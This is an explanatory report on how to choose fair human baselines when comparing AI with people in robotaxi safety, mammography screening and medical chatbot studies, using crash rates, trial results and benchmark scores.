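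Waymo is a better comparison for Tesla, because both companies file the same federal reports. Tesla began removing its on-board monitors in January 2026. Motorhead counted 24 Tesla crashes in nearly two million driverless miles through September, or about 12 per million (95% confidence interval roughly 8 to 18). Waymo had 7.4 reported crashes per million driverless miles in the IIHS study, when the rules required companies to report more minor damage. Tesla's rate therefore looks higher, although the two fleets drove in different cities. Three of the 24 crashes happened while a remote employee was driving the car, so they may not count as driverless.

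### Stopped school buses

A car that illegally passes a stopped school bus usually doesn't hit anyone, so the violation doesn't affect a crash rate. Austin's school district told Waymo in November 2025 that the company's cars had done this 19 times since the school year began. Waymo recalled its software the following month. NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 to examine whether an earlier recall worked. The NTSB is also investigating, and neither agency appears to have published a final finding by early December.

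NHTSA's crash reports would not have revealed the problem. In a June letter released by Senator Markey's office (2026), Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out that companies don't have to include such incidents. The senators asked the agency to require companies to report them, along with mileage. That would allow a count of illegal passes per mile, but a fleet that works mainly at night would do well by that measure simply because it seldom meets a school bus.

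The number of stopped school buses a car meets is a better denominator than miles for judging how often it passes them illegally. Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles in a school term, meets 2,000 stopped buses and illegally passes 20. That is only two violations per million miles, which sounds negligible, but it is 1% of encounters. The fleet's rate would be five times the human rate if people illegally pass 0.2% of the stopped buses they meet, and a third of the human rate if they pass 3%.

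Nobody seems to have published the percentage of human drivers who illegally pass stopped school buses. American school bus drivers count illegal passes on one day each year, and national estimates based on their counts have been around 40 million per school year. Illegal passing is clearly common, but the bus drivers don't count the drivers who stop. Cameras on the buses could record both groups and show whether robotaxis do better or worse than people at the same stops.

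A reader of Koopman's newsletter argued that most drivers break traffic laws every day, and that robotaxis should be judged by whether they save lives overall. Koopman answered that people would compare robotaxis with humans "on an incident-by-incident basis" because society will demand it, though he conceded that this wasn't the best approach in purely utilitarian terms. The reader has a fair argument against banning a fleet over 19 violations if it prevents many injuries, but a weak one for leaving the fault alone, since every car runs the same program and Waymo can correct it. Investigators can tell whether the recall worked without a human baseline, by comparing the rate of violations per bus encounter before and after it.

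### Comparing crashes in similar conditions

Researchers have tried to compare situations using crash records alone. *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used 2,100 crashes of vehicles with automated or assisted driving and 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. It matched crashes from similar circumstances, then looked for conditions more common in one group. Automated vehicles generally did better, but their estimated odds of a crash were 5.25 times those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and 1.98 times when turning.

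Matching removes some differences between the two groups, but the study still has no data on trips that ended safely. If robotaxis do more of their driving at dusk than people do, dusk will be overrepresented in their crashes even if they handle it well. The 5.25 is therefore a good reason to investigate dusk driving, but it doesn't measure how much more dangerous dusk driving is in a robotaxi. The study also predates almost all of Waymo's driverless miles.

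### Choosing and weighting the tests

A tester who creates the situations and counts every outcome knows the denominator. Tesla's European evidence includes over 230,000 tests at features such as traffic lights, crosswalks and roundabouts in six cities, with an overall pass rate above 99%. At roundabouts, FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 tests and failed about 77, though Tesla reports no safety-critical event. Tesla selected the routes, and the 98.9% pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how people would do on the same tests.

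*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) reports a University of Michigan test of Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation. Outside researchers chose 14 situations from an existing library, including another car cutting in, an unprotected left turn and a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. The types of crash these situations cover made up 63.3% of reported crashes in the surrounding county in 2021.

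The researchers used human driving to set the difficulty. For the cut-in test, they took 11,701 real examples and calculated how hard the automated car would have to brake in each version to avoid a crash. They classed a version as high-risk if fewer than 1% of human drivers had braked that hard. They discarded trivial cases and those harder than any person had managed, and deliberately included more of the difficult ones.

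Autoware passed six of the 14 situations. It ran each case three times, and a single collision in any run meant it failed the whole situation. It hit the pedestrian away from the crosswalk in 79% of cases and collided in 2.6% of unprotected left turns, but both situations counted equally as failures. These percentages are not real-world risks, because the tests contained so many hard cases. Requiring zero collisions may also be stricter than a human baseline, since a competent person might fail some of the high-risk cases.

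A second test weighted situations by how often they occur. Liu and colleagues simulated traffic whose human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to Michigan's real rate of 3.00. They made the surrounding cars behave dangerously more often than real ones do and corrected for this in the results. If a dangerous cut-in were 100 times as common in the test as on the road, a crash it caused would count as a hundredth of a crash. This method gives an ordinary rate per mile without billions of miles of driving. Autoware crashed about once every 330 miles, or roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human.

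That result is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis, which the researchers expect to perform better than Autoware. They also tested a Tesla running an older version of FSD on a real track, using a dummy car and a dummy child in two of the situations. It passed all ten cases, but a car that failed a quarter of such cases would pass ten in a row about 6% of the time.

The simulation also gave Autoware the exact position of every road user, so the test couldn't show whether Autoware would fail to detect someone. Random traffic on each lap makes it harder for a company to train its software for the test. But the crash rate still depends on how realistically the simulated drivers behave. The researchers based them on Michigan, so a city with more cyclists or worse weather would need different simulated traffic and might get a different result.

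## Medical imaging and screening: which clinician, in which setting

Tesla's roundabout results were hard to interpret because nobody had put human drivers through the same tests. Medical researchers can avoid that problem with a reader study, in which clinicians and an AI system judge the same stored cases outside normal care. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of people with a disease whom the reader flags, and specificity, the share of people without it whom the reader clears.

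Breast screening has some of the best evidence, including a large randomized trial, and an unusually clear dispute over the human baseline. In the United States, one person usually reads each mammogram (a breast X-ray), while in much of Europe two people do.

### What is true, and how well people do

The reference standard is what researchers treat as the truth about each patient, and the human baseline is how often clinicians match it. If a study uses a radiologist's opinion as the truth, the AI can't beat that radiologist, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. Cancer researchers therefore prefer a biopsy, or a period of follow-up in which no cancer appears.

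Even biopsy results partly depend on the human readers, because women have a biopsy only if somebody recalls them for more tests. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) studied 45,602 women screened by Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Between them, the two original readers had flagged 100% of the cancers found at screening, almost by definition. A cancer that only the AI spotted would have looked like a false alarm.

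Warren and colleagues dealt with this by following the women for 39 months and also counting interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, and cancers found at the next round. Everyone's measured sensitivity falls, to around 50%, but the AI can now be scored as right when the readers were wrong. This may give the AI too much credit, because recalling a woman whose cancer was diagnosed three years later counts as correct even though tests at the time might have found nothing.

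### How a reader study can misjudge people

Disease is usually far more common in reader studies than in the clinic. About seven women in 1,000 have cancer at screening, but *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms*, a small study from July 2026, used 10 cancers in 30 cases. Readers who notice that a third of the cases are cancers may become quicker to flag the next one. Readers also know that a missed cancer won't harm anyone and that a false alarm won't send a healthy woman for a biopsy.

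Readers in a study may also have less information than they would in practice. Radiologists normally compare a mammogram with the woman's earlier ones. *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* reports that most studies find this reduces false alarms without changing how many cancers they detect. A study that withholds earlier images will therefore tend to understate human specificity.

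The choice of readers matters at least as much. In the July 2026 study, radiologists with up to ten years in their post had a sensitivity of 72%, compared with 53% for trainees, so an AI with a sensitivity of 60% would have beaten the trainees but not the radiologists. Sensitivity also varies widely among qualified radiologists. OBG Management (2008) describes a study of 123 radiologists reading mammograms of women with possible symptoms, in which sensitivity ranged from 27% to 100%, with a median of 79%.

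Studies conflict on whether people read images differently in a laboratory than in the clinic. In *The "laboratory" effect* (2008), Gur and colleagues had nine experienced radiologists reread mammograms they had already read in the clinic. The radiologists' clinical readings were significantly better and varied less from one radiologist to another. But in *Screening Mammography* (2013), Soh, Lee and colleagues found reasonable agreement between ten readers' clinical and test decisions, with somewhat higher scores in the test. They suggest that readers in the earlier research had extra help in the clinic, such as ultrasound images. Agreement in their study was lowest when readers had no earlier mammograms. Adding a few points to the human score therefore can't correct a reader study, since even the direction of the error depends on how the researchers ran it.

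Pooled results from many studies give a better idea of how much the setting matters. According to *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, AI had a pooled area under the curve (AUC) of 0.87 on standard digital mammograms in reader studies, compared with 0.81 for humans. AUC is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two performed about equally well. Laboratory conditions may have made people look worse than they are, while the clinical records may, for the reason described above, have made them look better. The two effects are hard to separate.

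### Two early comparisons

For years, most studies couldn't support a comparison with clinicians. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals in detecting diseases* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 82 studies of AI that classified diseases from medical images. Only 25 tested the AI on patients from outside the data used to develop it, and only 14 of those gave the same cases to clinicians. In those 14, sensitivity was 87.0% for AI and 86.4% for clinicians, and specificity was 92.5% for AI and 90.5% for clinicians. The comparison used each study's most accurate result, which may have favored the AI if researchers had tried several versions. Some fields still have few such comparisons. *Performance of image-based deep learning models for aortic dissection segmentation and diagnosis*, an April 2026 review of AI for detecting tears in the aorta, found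 four studies that compared it with clinicians, with 13 clinicians in total.

McKinney and colleagues, in *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), compared one Google system with two human baselines. The first was radiologists' decisions in routine care. The AI's rate of missed cancers was 9.4 percentage points lower than theirs in the American data and 2.7 points lower in the British data, where it was compared with the first of two readers. Its false alarm rate was also lower in both countries. The second baseline was the performance of six radiologists in a reader study. The AI outperformed all six, and its AUC was 11.5 points above their average.

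McKinney and colleagues also used the British data to simulate what would happen if the AI took part in double reading. They found that it could do 88% of the second reader's work without a meaningful loss of accuracy. This result is less striking than the AI beating six radiologists, but it is much closer to a decision a health service might have to make.

### A fixed target

A trial can also measure an AI system against targets set in advance instead of a human comparator. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) tested IDx-DR against targets of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. IDx-DR checks for eye damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the image. The reference standard was a specialist reading center's judgment, based on more detailed images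 than the AI received.

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites, and 819 had results that could be fully analyzed. Measured sensitivity was 87.2% and measured specificity was 90.7%, so both met their targets. However, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could still have been below the target.

Recruiting weak readers can't make a fixed target easier to meet. But someone still has to choose the target, and a clinic can't tell from a sensitivity target of 85% whether its patients will be better off. Abràmoff and colleagues cite older studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found between about a third and three-quarters of cases, which suggests that the target was demanding. Even a less sensitive system might have been an improvement for a patient who would otherwise have had no eye examination.

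### One reader or two

In double reading, two people judge each mammogram, and a third person or a panel settles disagreements in a step called arbitration. The second reader catches some cancers the first missed but also adds false alarms, and arbitration removes many of those false alarms.

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a Danish study of 257,671 mammograms, found that the first reader alone had a sensitivity of 63.7% and a specificity of 97.8%. Double reading with arbitration raised sensitivity to 73.9%, with a specificity of 97.9%.

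Suppose an AI has a sensitivity of 70% and the same specificity as the first reader. Among 10,000 women, 100 of whom have cancer, the results would be:

| Who reads the mammograms | Cancers found | Cancers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human reader | 64 | 36 | 218 |
| The AI alone | 70 | 30 | 218 |
| Two human readers with arbitration | 74 | 26 | 208 |

As with taxi drivers, the useful baseline is whoever does the work now. A health service that uses one reader per scan would miss 17% fewer cancers if it switched to the AI, while one that uses two would miss 15% more.

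A study could still report that this AI was "non-inferior" to double reading. Researchers in a non-inferiority study set a margin beforehand for how much worse the new method may be. The method passes if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies on the better side of that margin. With a margin of five percentage points, a large enough study would pass the AI in the table, although the AI misses four more cancers in every 100 than double reading does.

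### Google's AI in the NHS

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested a newer Google system on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five NHS services. They mainly compared it with the first reader, which they considered the fairest test against a typical human. In four of the five services, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. With 39 months of follow-up, the AI's sensitivity was 54.1% and the first reader's was 43.7%. The AI was non-inferior to the first reader, the second reader and the final decision after arbitration, using a margin of five percentage points.

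The recall rates make that last result look less impressive:

| Decision | Women recalled per 1,000 | With cancer, including cancers diagnosed later | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 55 | 7.5 | 47 |
| AI alone | 65 | 9.3 | 56 |
| NHS decision after arbitration | 40 | 8.0 | 32 |

Per 1,000 women screened, the AI would have recalled about 1.3 more with cancer than the full NHS process and about 24 more without it, or roughly three-quarters more false alarms. This was still within the margin for specificity because hardly anyone screened has cancer, so 24 more false alarms per 1,000 women lower specificity by only about 2.4 percentage points. Warren and colleagues suggest that future studies consider a different margin for specificity, and a much smaller one seems sensible.

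Some of the AI's lead in sensitivity probably also came from recalling more women. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* removed that advantage by setting another AI system's specificity equal to the first reader's, at 97.6%. The AI's sensitivity was then 68.3%, and the first reader's was 68.6%.

Warren and colleagues tested replacing the second reader with Google's AI. They had 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrate disputed cases from both the human-AI pairs and the human pairs, so that any laboratory effect would apply to both. One of the two centers also arbitrated cases that both readers had flagged. Before arbitration, the human-AI pairs flagged about a third of interval cancers, twice as many as the human pairs. After arbitration, the figures were 8.8% with the AI and 5.9% without it. Overall sensitivity was 49.2% with the AI and 48.0% without it, and the confidence interval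 for the difference ran from 0.7 percentage points worse to 3.2 points better.

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who did have cancer, but in 36 of the 84 cases where researchers could check the location, the AI had marked the wrong place. The arbitrators also faced many false alarms, and correctly rejected about three-quarters of the AI's.

Even without finding more cancers, the AI would reduce total reading time by an estimated 36% at one center and 44% at the other. This could help a lot because Britain is short of radiologists. But Digital Health's headline, *Google AI outperforms human doctors in detecting breast cancer*, is a different claim. It fits the comparison with a single reader much better than the comparison with the two-reader process.

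Kelly and colleagues also ran the AI in the background at two London services in 2023 and 2024, without letting it affect care. They had used data from around 2016 to set its threshold for recalling a woman. At first it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The researchers attributed the gap partly to newer X-ray machines and partly to human readers having become more selective since 2016. A human baseline from old records can therefore be out of date before an AI reaches the clinic.

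### The Swedish trial

The MASAI trial avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning 105,934 Swedish women to either standard double reading or reading with AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports the final results.

The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. Because a human still read every mammogram, the trial compared two ways of organizing radiologists' work rather than testing AI against people.

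The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which is a good measure because these cancers mostly come to light through symptoms, however the AI or the radiologists assessed the mammogram. There were 82 with AI support and 93 with double reading, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The trial had to rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI support. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI support narrowly passed.

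Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers in the trial. Chance could easily explain that difference, and the true effect could be anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The reduction in radiologists' work is much more certain, at 44% fewer readings. A health service would have to decide whether the reduced workload is worth a small risk of missing more cancers.

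The trial also found higher sensitivity with AI support (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and this difference was statistically significant. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. But the trial measured sensitivity as the share of all screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening. The published figures imply about 76 more cancers found at screening with AI but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 or so may have been caught years early, which could save lives, while some might never have caused any harm. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks the extra cancers suggest a real benefit, since most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Comparing the number of cancers in the two groups at later screening rounds would better show whether the benefit is real.

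The result also comes from only one version of the software. When researchers ran a newer version on Norwegian mammograms, it gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. Under MASAI's rule, two radiologists would therefore have read more of the mammograms showing those cancers. The two versions performed about the same on interval cancers.

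### Other trials and their baselines

The percentage gain in other trials means little without knowing who read the mammograms in the comparison group. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review, gives these figures:

| Trial | What the AI did | Human baseline | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI, Sweden | Chose one or two readers and marked suspicious areas | Two readers | 29% more |
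| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced one of two readers | Two readers | 4% more |
| ScreenTrustCAD, Sweden | Replaced both initial readers | Two readers | 2% fewer |
| AI-STREAM, South Korea | Assisted one reader | One reader | 14% more |

The review calculates an average increase of 13% across the three trials but advises against using that average because the trials were designed to answer different questions. The third row is the strongest sign that an AI might match two radiologists, since its confidence interval ran from 7% fewer cancers to 4% more. Even there, people made the final decision on the cases the AI flagged.

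The 14% result from South Korea is useful for countries where one reader checks each scan, but it doesn't show that one radiologist with AI would match two without it.

Two other studies used AI in ordinary screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (2025), a German study of more than 460,000 women, found that cancer detection was about 18% higher with AI. But radiologists chose when to use it, and the researchers could adjust only for the differences between the groups that they had measured. In Britain, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) added AI to normal double reading as an extra check. The AI flagged another 1,345 women, about one in eight. Human readers dismissed most of these flags and recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. This design is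 very unlikely to miss more cancers than double reading alone, so the drawbacks to weigh are the 44 false alarms and the extra reading.

### What regulators compare with

American rules for software that points out possible disease on a scan require evidence that it improves the reader's performance, so the baseline is the same kind of doctor working without the software. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance on such studies, *Clinical Performance Assessment*, accepts case sets in which disease is more common than in practice, but asks for readers who are representative of the product's intended users. This guards against exaggerating the software's benefit by testing it with trainees, but it doesn't require one American radiologist using AI to match two European radiologists.

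The FDA handled IDx-DR differently because no doctor would read the images. It authorized the system in April 2018 based on the trial with fixed targets. The right comparator therefore depends on the job the software will do, and a product approved as an assistant hasn't been shown to work alone.

In Britain, NHS breast screening requires two human readers, so replacing one with AI would require a change in national guidelines. Times Higher Education's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* quotes the researcher Clarisse de Vries as saying that the UK National Screening Committee, an advisory body, does not recommend AI for the program.

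A much larger trial may change that. The NHS has begun recruiting for EDITH, which will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world’s largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and cost £10 million over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). According to Yesil (*AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, 2026), the trial will test AI as a replacement for the second reader at 30 sites. If so, the NHS will compare the AI with the person whose work it would take over, in the setting where it would be used. With that many women, EDITH could also use a much tighter margin for interval cancers than MASAI's 20%.

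## Medical chatbots: doctors, patients and what they would do otherwise

A program that reads mammograms does a job that radiologists already do, so it is fairly clear whom to compare it with. The right comparison for a medical chatbot is less clear. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, and will answer almost any health question from anyone. Depending on who is asking, the alternative may be a specialist, a family doctor, a web search or no advice at all. Most published comparisons use doctors, sometimes under conditions that no clinic would impose.

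### Microsoft's hard cases

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, reports the widest gap between AI and doctors. It turns 304 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI reads two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then gives one diagnosis. One language model has the case file and reveals only the information requested. Another compares the diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

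Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, has one model play a panel of five doctors, including one who argues against the leading diagnosis and another who watches the cost. Running on OpenAI's o3 model, it got 80% of cases right, or 85.5% at its most accurate setting. The 21 human doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best got 41%.

Those doctors practiced in the United States or Britain and had a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They had no time limit and spent about 12 minutes on each case, but they could not use search engines, chatbots or any other outside resource. Nori and colleagues had good reason to forbid these, since the answers were online. But a doctor with a baffling case would normally look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist, and the study prevented all three.

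The fourfold gap therefore shows that the system beats a lone generalist working from memory on cases the journal chose for their difficulty, but not that a hospital would diagnose more patients correctly by using the system. The result could matter to a doctor in a remote clinic with no specialist to call, though even that doctor would probably have a reference book.

Nori and colleagues ask whether such systems should be compared with single doctors or with whole hospital teams. A team would be closer to the care these patients received, but the answer key is the diagnosis the journal published, so the team that reached it would automatically get a nearly perfect score. Unpublished cases would allow a fairer test, because doctors could search and consult freely.

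The study measured accuracy and the cost of tests, but not harm. None of the 304 patients was healthy, so the study couldn't measure false alarms either. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 patients, ten of whom have a rare disease. A system that recognizes 80% of such cases would find eight, and a doctor who recognizes 20% would find two. But if the system also wrongly flagged 3% of the other patients, about 300 people would be sent for tests they didn't need.

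### OpenAI's comparisons with doctors

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, scores replies to realistic health conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, doctors working alone scored worse than even the models of September 2024, though they could improve those models' replies by editing them. By April 2025, unedited replies from GPT-4.1 and o3 were outscoring doctors. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors don't normally write chat-style answers to medical questions. A doctor who would usually ask the patient to come in for an examination may give good advice and still score badly on a written reply.

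A harder version followed in 2026. For HealthBench Professional, Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) collected an answer to every task from a doctor in the matching specialty, with unlimited time and web access. In about a third of the tasks, doctors were deliberately trying to make the models fail. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

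| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Doctors | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.1 |

A specialist with unlimited time is more than most patients ever get, so this result is harder to dismiss than Microsoft's. But the version OpenAI built for clinicians was the one that led the doctors by 15 points. GPT-5.4 by itself was only 4.4 points ahead.

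OpenAI has also had doctors judge the replies. Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* describes a comparison in which one group of doctors wrote answers, again with unlimited time and internet access, and a separate panel compared them with model answers across 3,500 reviews. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers higher than the doctors' on measures including accuracy, communication, completeness and usefulness.

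These scores and ratings measure the quality of a reply, not the harm it might do. HealthBench combines safety with qualities such as clear communication, so a model could gain points for good explanations while missing more emergencies. OpenAI also designed the tests and made the winning products. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* says that the company's network of doctors helps define a good response, and that this work lets the company both measure and improve ChatGPT. The models have probably had more practice at meeting that definition than the doctors they were compared with.

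### Harm from leaving something out

A chatbot can hurt a patient by recommending the wrong drug or by failing to mention an urgent test. Counting only bad recommendations favors chatbots that say little. Suppose two chatbots each handle the same 100 cases. The first recommends something dangerous in one case and misses something vital in 14 others, while the second recommends something dangerous in three cases and misses something vital in four others. The first looks three times as safe if only bad recommendations count, but it could seriously harm 15 patients, compared with seven for the second.

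Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025, updated 2026), in *First, do NOHARM*, counted both harmful actions and harmful omissions. They chose 100 cases across ten specialties from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. For each case they listed the actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all. Three doctors, at least two of them specialists, rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 meant that carrying it out could. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed.

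The AI systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. Tools that look up medical references before answering did best.

Wu and colleagues also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing. That adviser would make a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so even the worst system was about a third less dangerous than recommending nothing, and the best was about 92% less dangerous. Doing nothing is a very low standard for a doctor, but it may be a realistic baseline for someone who faces a long wait for a specialist. These percentages aren't rates of actual injury, because the study selected cases with enough detail and clinical significance, and nobody acted on the answers.

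For a human baseline, the researchers recruited 101 American generalists, about half of them from academic medical centers. Each wrote plans for six cases: two with web searches and standard references but no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available in a chat window, and two with any tool they liked. A language model scored the plans against the specialists' ratings, and its scores agreed with those of human doctors about as well as the doctors' scores agreed with one another.

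The doctors did better with AI available than without it, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. They sent GPT-5.4 an average of only 1.8 messages in the cases where they used it, and they often left its good suggestions out of their plans. Plans that included all of its recommendations would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual plans and GPT-5.4 as the doctors had used it.

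The comparison is fairer than Microsoft's because the unassisted doctors had their usual references. It may still understate how well they practice, because the scoring was strict about omissions. Many of these concerned counseling and follow-up, and a doctor may not bother to write down that a patient should come back if the symptoms get worse. However, the instructions asked for complete answers, and the models received nearly the same instructions.

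Generalists are also only part of the status quo in these cases, since each original patient's doctor was already asking a specialist. The study is most relevant to the period before the specialist replies, or to places without one. It can't show that AI is better than specialists, because specialists supplied most of the ratings that defined a good answer.

### Clinics in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI on real patients. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship year. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checks the officer's notes during the visit. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow one for advice the officer can ignore, and a red alert that the officer has to read before continuing.

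The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits and compared officers who had the tool with officers who didn't. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI. Independent doctors who reviewed visit records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool.

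The effect on patients was much less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, and chance could explain the difference. The published figures imply that reviewers found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI. Most of those errors evidently didn't stop people from recovering, perhaps because many common illnesses get better anyway. Some of the improvement may also have been in the officers' notes rather than their care, since the reviewers saw only what the officers had written down.

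A randomized trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed between April and July 2025. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analyzed data from 9,347 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinical officers had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

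But after adjusting for the clinic and the officer, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI. The direction probably changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the other, while another had 90 and 585. As in the freeway example, an overall rate can mislead when two groups work in different places. The adjusted result wasn't statistically significant either, and is compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

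The officers with AI wrote better notes, and experts were more likely to judge their diagnoses and treatment plans appropriate. The tool might have helped more if the officers had followed its advice more often. They followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated 92% as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree.

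The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Reviewers linked none of the 27 hospitalizations and six deaths during the study to the AI, but Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't prove equal safety, and that detecting a modest difference in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. The trial could also miss rare benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with catching a baby's heart defect that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Catching such a defect could add years to a child's life without changing the 14-day failure rate.

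Penda already audited its care and gave its staff regular feedback, so the human baseline was probably better than in many Kenyan clinics. The same tool might help more where care is worse, or less where staff have no time to read its alerts. Newer models may give better advice than GPT-4o.

### When the public asks

Members of the public have to decide what to tell a chatbot and whether to believe its answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how well people do this. They gave 1,298 adults in Britain written descriptions of everyday medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or a trusted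 website, often the NHS's.

Three doctors agreed on the right level of care for each case, and four others listed the conditions worth considering. The researchers also gave the full case descriptions directly to the chatbots:

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
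| People using their usual sources | Significantly more often than chatbot users | About as often as chatbot users |

People using their usual sources had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition that chatbot users had. If a third of chatbot users named one, about 47% of the other group would have done so.

Information was lost in both directions between users and chatbots. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about two-thirds to three-quarters of the conversations, partly because people left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a chatbot suggested a relevant condition, many users left it out of their final answer. Two people described a severe headache with a stiff neck, caused in this case by bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o told one to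 seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

The study measured accuracy rather than harm, since nobody was really ill. But participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. People with real symptoms might try harder, give more detail or panic.

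The main reason for caution is that the researchers collected the data in late 2024. A current chatbot may be better at asking follow-up questions, and might get much better results. Higher exam scores wouldn't prove this, because Bean and colleagues found that the models' scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using the models. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't predict the result well either, because the simulated patients did better than real people.

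### Three different comparisons

The "AI against humans" result in these studies can mean any of three things, and each helps with a different decision:

| Comparison | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|
| Model alone and person without it | Whether the model could take over the task |
| Person with the model and person without it | Whether to give people the model |
| Model alone and person with it | Whether the person's involvement improves the result |

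Doing better in one comparison doesn't imply doing better in another. In the study by Wu and colleagues, AI helped the doctors, although many models did better alone than the doctors did with AI. In the study by Bean and colleagues, the models also did best alone, but people did no better with them than without them, and were worse at naming the condition. Someone who saw only the 94.9% might recommend chatbots to the public, while someone who saw only the second row of that table might conclude that the chatbots knew very little medicine.

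The chatbots' 94.9% score "alone" can also be misleading, because they were given descriptions that doctors had carefully written. A sick person at home has no such description to paste in. A chatbot that interviewed patients well might get closer to that score, but a test would have to include the interview to show this.

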